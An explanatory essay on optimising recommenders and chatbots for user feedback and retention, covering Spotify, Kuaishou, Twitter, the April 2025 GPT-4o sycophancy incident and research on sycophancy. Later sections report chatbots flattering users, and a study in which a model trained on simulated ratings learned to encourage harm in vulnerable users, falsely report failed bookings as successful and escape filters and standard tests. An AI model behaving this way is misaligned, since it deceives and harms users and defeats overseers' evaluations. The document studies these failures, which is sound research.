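Spotify's older method recommended the podcast that a user was most likely to try. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, point out that people often don't stick with the shows they are most likely to try. Their new reward is the number of days on which the user listens to the recommended show over the next 60 days, so ten hours of listening in one day earns no more than a short listen.

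The researchers solved the credit assignment problem by crediting each recommendation only with later listening to the same show, rather than with everything the user did on Spotify in those two months. One recommendation is a tiny part of two months of listening, and they compare measuring its effect to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects someone's lifelong health. In an illustrative experiment, crediting only the same show reduced the amount of data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a general-purpose method.

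The simplification ignores side effects. A new show may replace one the user would have enjoyed as much, or a bad recommendation may annoy someone into closing the app. People might also have found the show without the recommendation. To check this, the team sometimes chose a show for a user but didn't display the recommendation. These users were about ten times less likely to discover the show, so recommendations caused most of the discoveries credited to them.

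The system ranks shows that are new to the user by

$$\text{score}=P(\text{listen})\times(1+D)$$

where D is the predicted number of days on which the user will return to the show after a first listen. Suppose a comedy show has a 10 per cent chance of a first listen and two expected return days, and a history show has a 6 per cent chance and six return days. The comedy scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 and the history show 0.06 × 7 = 0.42. The older method would have recommended the comedy.

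In the first A/B test, each user saw a banner recommending one podcast from a short list of Spotify's own shows. Among users for whom the method could make a difference, those assigned to the new method spent 81 per cent more minutes on the recommended show over 60 days and listened on 32 per cent more days, though fewer of them tried the show at all. The median number of minutes also rose by more than 80 per cent, so the increase wasn't due to a few devoted fans.

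A second test lasted nine weeks and changed a whole row of recommendations, drawn from tens of thousands of shows. This time Maystre and colleagues measured all podcast listening on the app, which was 1.7 per cent higher in the eighth week. The number of users who found at least one show they kept listening to rose by 5.4 per cent. The increase in total listening is a better measure of how much people's habits changed, because it accounts for new shows replacing old ones. That increase took weeks to build up, so a shorter test would have missed much of it.

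### Predicting two months from the first week

A new podcast doesn't yet have 60 days of listening data, so Spotify's system at first assumed that listeners would return on the same number of days for every new show. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) found a way to estimate this number from the first days of listening and improve the estimate as more days pass. They first studied 200 older shows to learn how listening on each day relates to listening on later days. For a new show, the method starts with the average of the older shows and adjusts it when listeners return more or less than expected.

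The full method tracks 59 separate days. With the first week treated as a single measurement, the update is

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}=\hat r+\frac{c}{s+v/n}\,(x-\hat x),\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}=\sigma^2-\frac{c^2}{s+v/n}$$

Here r̂ is the expected number of return days over the whole period, σ is the uncertainty about it as a standard deviation, and n is the number of listeners so far. The average listener was expected to return on x̂ days in the first week and actually returned on x. The other numbers come from the older shows: s is how much first-week averages vary between shows, v is how much listeners of the same show vary, and c is the covariance between a show's first-week average and its full total.

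Suppose the average show gets 3.6 return days in total, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and one of those days falls in the first week. Let s be 0.09, v be 1.8 and c be 0.315. These numbers are invented, but the total and its spread are close to those of real Spotify shows, where the middle half ranged from 2.6 to 4.6 days. Twenty people try a new show and return on an average of 1.4 days in the first week, which is 0.4 more than expected. The fraction is 0.315/(0.09 + 1.8/20) = 1.75, so the estimate rises by 1.75 × 0.4 = 0.7 days, to 4.3.

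| Evidence about the new show | Expected return days | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 listeners, 1.4 days each in the first week | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 180 listeners with the same average | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| A million listeners with the same average | 5.0 | 1.1 |

Increasing the number of listeners from 180 to a million hardly helps, because the remaining uncertainty is about what people will do after the first week. This limits the claim that reactions scale, since a company with more users collects more first-week data but still has to wait for data from the second month. For real shows, McDonald and colleagues calculated that eight days of data from unlimited listeners would explain half the variation between shows, and a month of data would explain 95 per cent.

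The method also uses Thompson sampling to choose which new shows to try. For each recommendation, it draws a random number from the range of plausible values for each show and picks the show with the highest number. Shows whose value is still uncertain therefore get a chance, while those that are almost certainly poor stop being recommended.

The team tested the method on recorded listening data against two simpler ones. The first, which rewarded a return on the day after discovery, did well for about a month but then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that weren't the best over two months. The second waited for complete results, so it had none to guide its choices for the first 60 days. The predictive method performed almost as well as a hypothetical one given all 60 days of results immediately. Early returns therefore helped predict the later result but were a poor reward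 by themselves.

An extended paper with the same main title, *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), reports a two-month A/B test on hundreds of millions of Spotify users. The tested version used the early predictions but ranked shows by expected score, without the random draws. The control group had the earlier 60-day system.

| Change per recommendation seen | Recent shows | All shows |
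|---|---|---|
| First listens | Nearly +30% | Slightly fewer |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

Spotify then introduced the method for all users. The gains are large for such a test, but they cover only listening that began with a click on a recommendation in one row of the app, not total listening.

A company could use the same method to predict from a chatbot user's first week whether they will still be using it after two months. As with Cowen's predictions of well-being, the chatbot could learn to exploit the prediction, for example by ending each chat on a cliffhanger that brings people back in the first week but not in the fourth. Spotify's recommender has less room to do this because it can only choose among finished podcasts.

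### Kuaishou and the time until the next visit

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained Kuaishou's recommender to shorten the time people spend away from the app. If T_i is the gap between the end of a user's session i and the start of the next one, the system tries to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}T_i$$

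with γ set to 0.95, so that later gaps count slightly less.

Someone may watch a hundred videos in a session, and it is almost impossible to tell which of them brought that person back. Kuaishou already had models that predicted eight responses to a video, including long viewing, likes, comments and follows. Cai and colleagues simplified the problem by having the policy set a weight for each response instead of choosing videos directly. The app adds up the weighted predictions for every candidate video and shows the six with the highest totals. The policy therefore has to learn only which mix of responses to aim for with a given user, such as more follows and less viewing time.

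A second network, called the critic, estimates how long the user will stay away after a given choice of weights. Suppose someone requests videos three times, leaves, and comes back ten hours later. The critic moves its estimate for the third request towards ten hours. It moves its estimate for the second request towards its estimate for the third, and its estimate for the first towards its estimate for the second. Over many sessions, the estimates for early requests also come to reflect how long users stay away.

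Reinforcement learning normally discounts future rewards at every step. If the discount were 5 per cent per request, a gap at the end of a hundred-request session would have less than 1 per cent of its full weight at the first request. Cai and colleagues therefore applied the discount only between sessions.

They also had to deal with noise, because people open an app sooner or later for reasons such as holidays and exams. They divided each gap by a rough prediction of it, and capped the result at 3:

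$$r=\min\left\{\frac{T}{(1-p)\,T_{60}},\;3\right\}$$

T₆₀ is the length of time that 60 per cent of all gaps are shorter than, and p is the predicted chance that this user returns within it. Suppose T₆₀ is 20 hours. A regular user with a 90 per cent chance of returning has a predicted gap of 2 hours. If the actual gap is 3 hours, dividing it by the predicted gap gives 1.5, which is worse than expected. An occasional user with a 20 per cent chance has a predicted gap of 16 hours, so a return after 12 hours gives 0.75, which is better than expected. Without this correction, the system would mostly learn that regular users return quickly. The team also trained separate policies for very active and less active users.

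The gap between visits can be measured only after a session ends, so the team added a faster reward for watch time, likes, comments and similar responses. This helps the policy learn, but it means Kuaishou did not train on return visits alone.

In the live test, the control group had weights chosen by a standard search method. The differences settled after about 100 days.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
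| How often people opened the app | +0.450% |
| Daily users | +0.2% |
| Retention after one day | +0.053% |
| Retention after seven days | +0.063% |

The new system added about 2,000 daily users for every million. Cai and colleagues say changes of this size are well above the threshold for statistical significance on such a large platform, and Kuaishou adopted the system. The gains are much smaller than Chai's increase of up to 30 per cent in day-30 retention, but Chai compared its reward models with a chatbot without one, while Kuaishou's control group already had a tuned recommender.

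The reward has no minimum gap between sessions, so someone who puts the phone down at midnight and picks it up ten minutes later counts as a greater success than someone who comes back the next evening. Whether the quick return is good for the user depends on why they came back.

### When people consume more than they want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) present a mathematical model of people who act against their own considered preferences. Their opening example is a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and may refill it, although the guest hopes someone will take it away. They assume that a company wants to make users happy but can see only what users do.

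In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences are the ones that count. The user consumes a series of items, such as videos. Each is worth v on average while the reflective side is interested, and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective side is still interested. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to impulse and pulls the user on to the next one, even if the reflective side has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The expected number of items in a visit, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are

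$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the items they consume on impulse afterwards. If S would be negative, the user's reflective side doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items per visit. The table shows what happens as the company makes its videos more moreish.

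| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | None, because the user stays away | 0 (a visit would cost 4) |

The company sees visits getting longer and concludes that the videos are improving, until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the longest visits always leave the user with no net benefit. But better videos can lengthen visits too. If q rises until the user wants 15 items and p is zero, the visit also lasts 15 items but the benefit is 7.5, so the company can't distinguish the two cases by visit length.

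They suggest that companies use surveys to find out which case applies. At 80 per cent moreishness, for example, users would say they had wanted to watch ten videos but had watched 14. A company gets far fewer survey answers than clicks, but a small survey may be enough to show whether longer visits are a good sign.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by how likely the user was to respond, such as by replying, sharing or lingering. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown to each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered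 questions about all the tweets, which appeared in random order.

The table shows how the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets chosen by the ranking also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (+0.24), and readers felt worse about those opponents after seeing them (−0.17). Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking, but readers hardly wanted its tweets more overall, and they wanted the political ones less. This fits the crisps example, although the study did not test whether impulse was the reason.

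Milli and colleagues had expected Twitter's ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test how their rankings affect retention. Readers did feel slightly happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. If Twitter did test for retention, that wasn't enough to keep out tweets that upset people.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's ranking picked. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's stated wishes have their own biases, which is a problem for preference labels too. The test can't show what would happen if a whole platform worked this way, because it used so few tweets per person and Twitter's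 ranking had already picked half of them.

### When a return visit is good evidence

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users may prolong a visit on impulse, but they decide whether to start one by reflecting. A return visit is therefore better evidence than a long session that the user expects to benefit. Milli and colleagues mention a method by Agarwal and others that uses the timing of return visits to separate lasting value from momentary appeal.

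A single return doesn't show how much the user benefited. In the table of moreish videos, the user comes back at both zero and 80 per cent moreishness, although the benefit falls from 5 to 1. Real people have better things to do on some days than on others, so they would probably return more often to a product that helps them more. The frequency of visits is therefore somewhat more informative than a single return.

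The argument fails when people also open the app on impulse. Many people pick up their phones out of habit or because of a notification, and Kuaishou's reward counts every such visit. Spotify's reward is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires someone to return to the same show on many different days, though some of those returns will still be habit or the result of Spotify recommending the show again.

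It also fails when people misjudge how much they benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can accurately estimate the benefit of a visit. Someone who gets confident but wrong medical advice from a chatbot may be grateful and come back for more. Waiting 60 days helps only if the user discovers the mistake in that time.

A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how hard it can be to interpret continued use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign against late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted short videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed to a randomly chosen group. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and its total use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

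Luo and colleagues argue that people watched the celebrities, so the recommender learned to show them more videos of that kind. In their view, the recommender was correcting a mistaken estimate of people's tastes. They may be right that viewers preferred the new selection, but the platform had wanted them to sleep, and a reward based on use would have counted the campaign as a success.

Finally, people may return because their alternatives have become worse. At 90 per cent moreishness, the user in the table stays away because a visit has a net benefit of −4. Suppose this user has lost touch with friends after months of evenings on the app, and time elsewhere is now worth 0.5 instead of 1. The same visit then has a net benefit of 5.5, so the user comes back, although the app is no better and the user's life is worse. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their model leaves out addiction, in which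 past use changes what people get from later use and from going without. A company can't tell this user from one the app has helped by looking at return visits alone, so it would also need to measure how people are doing away from the app.

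## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval and flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had first tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it.

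OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### What the thumbs contributed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. About thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it said only that they had "likely" amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes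 favours agreeable answers.

Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, as an example with invented numbers shows (OpenAI did not publish its own). In this example, the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.8. A second new reward gives them the same scores as the first new one.

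| Weights | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main reward 0.8, either new reward 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Main reward 0.6, both new rewards 0.2 each | 0.60 | 0.68 |

An engineer who tested each new reward separately would see the candid reply win both times. Only the combination makes flattery the better choice.

OpenAI also didn't report results for a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery those ratings caused. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) have since provided some evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the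 question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are explicit feedback, while smiles and further messages are implicit. The GPT-4o case is still relevant to both because all of these signals record how people respond before they find out whether the advice was any good.

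### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, looked good too. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

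Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested these on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

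HH did well on implicit feedback, measured by how often users returned daily, as well as on user ratings. OpenAI used the return rate to choose between finished versions and, as far as its posts explain, did not train on it. The rate still favored the wrong version. Kleinberg and colleagues' case for trusting return visits fails when people misjudge how much they benefit, which flattery encourages. The averages in an A/B test can also hide harm to a minority, for example if a chatbot learns to manipulate only susceptible users.

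OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as HH was released. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". People who complain online may not be typical, and OpenAI did not report any fall in use. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

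That earlier version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these crises, and case reports can't show how many would have happened anyway.

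### What OpenAI says it optimises for

In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second post, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and that poor behaviour could block a release even when the A/B test looked good.

OpenAI stated its aims more fully in August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. It said it had changed how it used feedback, but did not explain how, or say whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still counted towards the reward.

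Dropping time spent as a measure of success removes the incentive to pad conversations. Tracking return visits is harder to defend after the April update, because the HH version of GPT-4o had made users more likely to return each day.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to favour models that keep users coming back. In August it made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A target like this affects which model a company releases, even though it is not a reward in training.

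### People prefer an AI that takes their side

The incident involved too many changes at once to show how people respond to flattery itself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in controlled experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often eleven AI models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models still took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

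The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, they chatted for eight rounds with GPT-4o about a real conflict of their own. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, GPT-4o had one of two sets of hidden instructions, either to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or to treat them as the reverse.

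The table shows how the agreeable version changed people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
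| Would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The last two rows resemble what thumbs ratings and return visits measure. A company that rewarded either would be training its chatbot to behave more like the version that made people less willing to apologise. Participants often called the agreeable AI "objective" or "fair", so many didn't recognise the flattery. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed human more, but the reply changed their view of the dispute about as much either way.

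However, Cheng and colleagues compared supportive replies with condemning ones and had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer support to condemnation, but are weaker evidence on whether they prefer it to balanced advice. In the live chats, nobody had independently judged who was right, so the agreeable version was probably correct some of the time. Participants also answered straight after the chat and said what they expected to do, so their answers don't show whether they came back or mended the quarrel.

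### Warmer models make more mistakes

A reward for pleasant reactions might encourage friendliness as well as flattery. Rewards for hearts and joyful responses also made Meta's chatbots friendlier. But friendliness can have drawbacks, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five language models to imitate the rewritten replies, and asked the original and warm models the same questions. The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests.

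| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief with the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The warm models therefore did worst with upset users, who may also be the most likely to want a warm reply.

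To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and in some cases better. The warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

One weakness is that the researchers' training for warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality. The validating language may have caused some of the agreement, and a model could perhaps learn to be kind without it. The models also learned by imitation, not from rewards based on people's reactions. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once a chatbot becomes warmer, but not how much warmer a reward for smiles or hearts would make it.

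### Hired raters also favour agreement

Preference labels don't avoid the problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons that crowd workers had made for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted the formula

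$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i}}$$

where φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if there is no difference, and α is how much the feature matters to raters. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. The raters also rewarded truth, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

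An effect of that size can still change a chatbot a great deal. If an agreeable answer wins 56 per cent of comparisons, its Bradley-Terry score is higher by Δ = ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. In the simplest case, where answers differ only in whether they agree, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Here p is the share of agreeable answers before training, p′ is the share afterwards, and β is the strength of the penalty. If p is 30 per cent, the raters' slight preference for agreeable answers raises the share to 41 per cent when β is 0.5, and to 83 per cent when β is 0.1.

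*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the general case, in which answers differ in many ways at once. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), training increases agreement, to a first approximation, if agreeable answers get a higher reward on average than the others. If agreeable answers are also vaguer or less accurate, and raters dislike that, training can reduce agreement instead. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced other kinds.

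The researchers also tested the same reward model on 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and other replies that corrected them. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher in 45 per cent of cases. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

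Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta argue that the bias in labels is weaker than this suggests, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. For three preference datasets, they had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

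| Who chose the answer | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers playing the user (HH-RLHF, the collection Sharma used) | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Ordinary users voting on answers to their own prompts (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Across all claims, crowd workers and ordinary users look similar. The right-hand column covers cases closer to Cheng's disputes, where the user is wrong about how to treat someone, and there users favoured agreement far more than crowd workers did. This is probably because users are being flattered themselves, while hired raters are reading about somebody else's quarrel. But the three collections also contain different questions and answers, and some of the narrower categories have little more than a hundred comparisons, so the exact sizes of the differences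 are uncertain.

Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't reliably help either. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges were told to play those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Labels have one practical advantage over thumbs ratings and smiles, because a company can tell its raters, but not its users, to mark down answers that agree with false claims.

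## An experiment with simulated users: learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user ratings can produce a chatbot that treats a few people badly and everyone else well. The averages in an A/B test would hide this behaviour. Experiments on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so other language models played the users. The chatbot learned to encourage gambling, drinking and theft in the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it for this, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

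### How the simulated users gave ratings

The chatbot was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for it to respond to. In most settings, a second copy of Llama took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used the probability that this simulated user gave to each rating:

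$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

If the simulated user put 70 per cent on a rating of 8 and 30 per cent on a 9, the reward was 8.3.

Real users mostly give feedback as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and only occasionally. The simulated users were bad at this, so the team converted their ratings instead. In each batch of 160 conversations, it counted the ten with the highest ratings as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down, and dropped the rest. It then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which resembles direct preference optimisation but doesn't need pairs of answers. KTO makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. The new version then held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

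| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Has a harmful habit and wants permission to continue | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Say the booking succeeded, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
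| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, Llama's behaviour was almost entirely harmless apart from some replies in the advice setting, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan "clever" and advised her on how to avoid notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

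Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive people for their own supposed benefit. It rarely gave a harmful motive without appealing to the user's well-being. The reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot reached its answers.

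### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for the failed bookings, since no user could see the error, but many people with a drinking problem would prefer honest advice. The team therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Those whose character notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those described as independent rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to pick them out.

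An example with invented ratings shows why. Easily influenced users rate encouragement 9 and careful advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and careful advice 8.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone careful advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages only the 2 per cent | 8.02 |

The company would see the average rise by 0.1 and probably count the new version as an improvement.

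When the chatbot can't be sure whom it is talking to, its best choice depends on p, the chance that the user is easily influenced. Encouragement earns more on average if

$$9p+2(1-p)>4p+8(1-p)$$

which is true when p is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. The team tested uncertainty by giving both kinds of user identical opening messages, so that the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. Half the users were easily influenced. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with them, and in 20 per cent of conversations with the others, whom it had presumably misjudged.

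The chatbot could also learn whom to manipulate from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In another version, the easily influenced users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the chatbot learned to encourage those who liked red. It learned this faster than it had from the character notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful.

This is a disadvantage of user feedback compared with preference labels. A chatbot usually has no information about the hired rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. It may have a lot of information about a user, especially if it has access to earlier conversations, and reading the user's face would give it more.

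### Filters, safety data and standard tests

The team tried to prevent the harm by mixing conventional safety data into every round of training. This helped little, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total.

GPT-4o mini was also used to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that it missed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o mini often missed this, although its instructions warned that users couldn't see booking errors.

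Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues used one test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy from Sharma and colleagues. One of the sycophancy tests checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests a wrong one. Training on user ratings often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2 per cent of users were easily influenced, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy chatbot much safer.

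This is understandable, because a quiz question contains no sign that the user is one the chatbot has learned to exploit. A company could look for the behaviour in conversations like the ones it trained on, but outside testers usually don't have those.

### Would real users have the same effect?

The experiment rewarded bad behaviour unusually well. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, simulated users who made the harmful choice had a good experience and rated the chatbot higher afterwards. The results are strong evidence that this kind of training will teach a model to exploit a weakness if some users have it and the model can recognise them. They can't show how often real people would reward harmful advice or how many have such a weakness, though the GPT-4o update is one reason to think that some do.

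Simulated users also differ from people in ways that affect results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds them too polite. When the researchers told the simulator to use fewer polite phrases, 11 of 18 test tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a related problem in training, where a model adapts to one simulator's habits and earns high rewards but becomes less reliable elsewhere. Using more varied simulated users reduced this problem.

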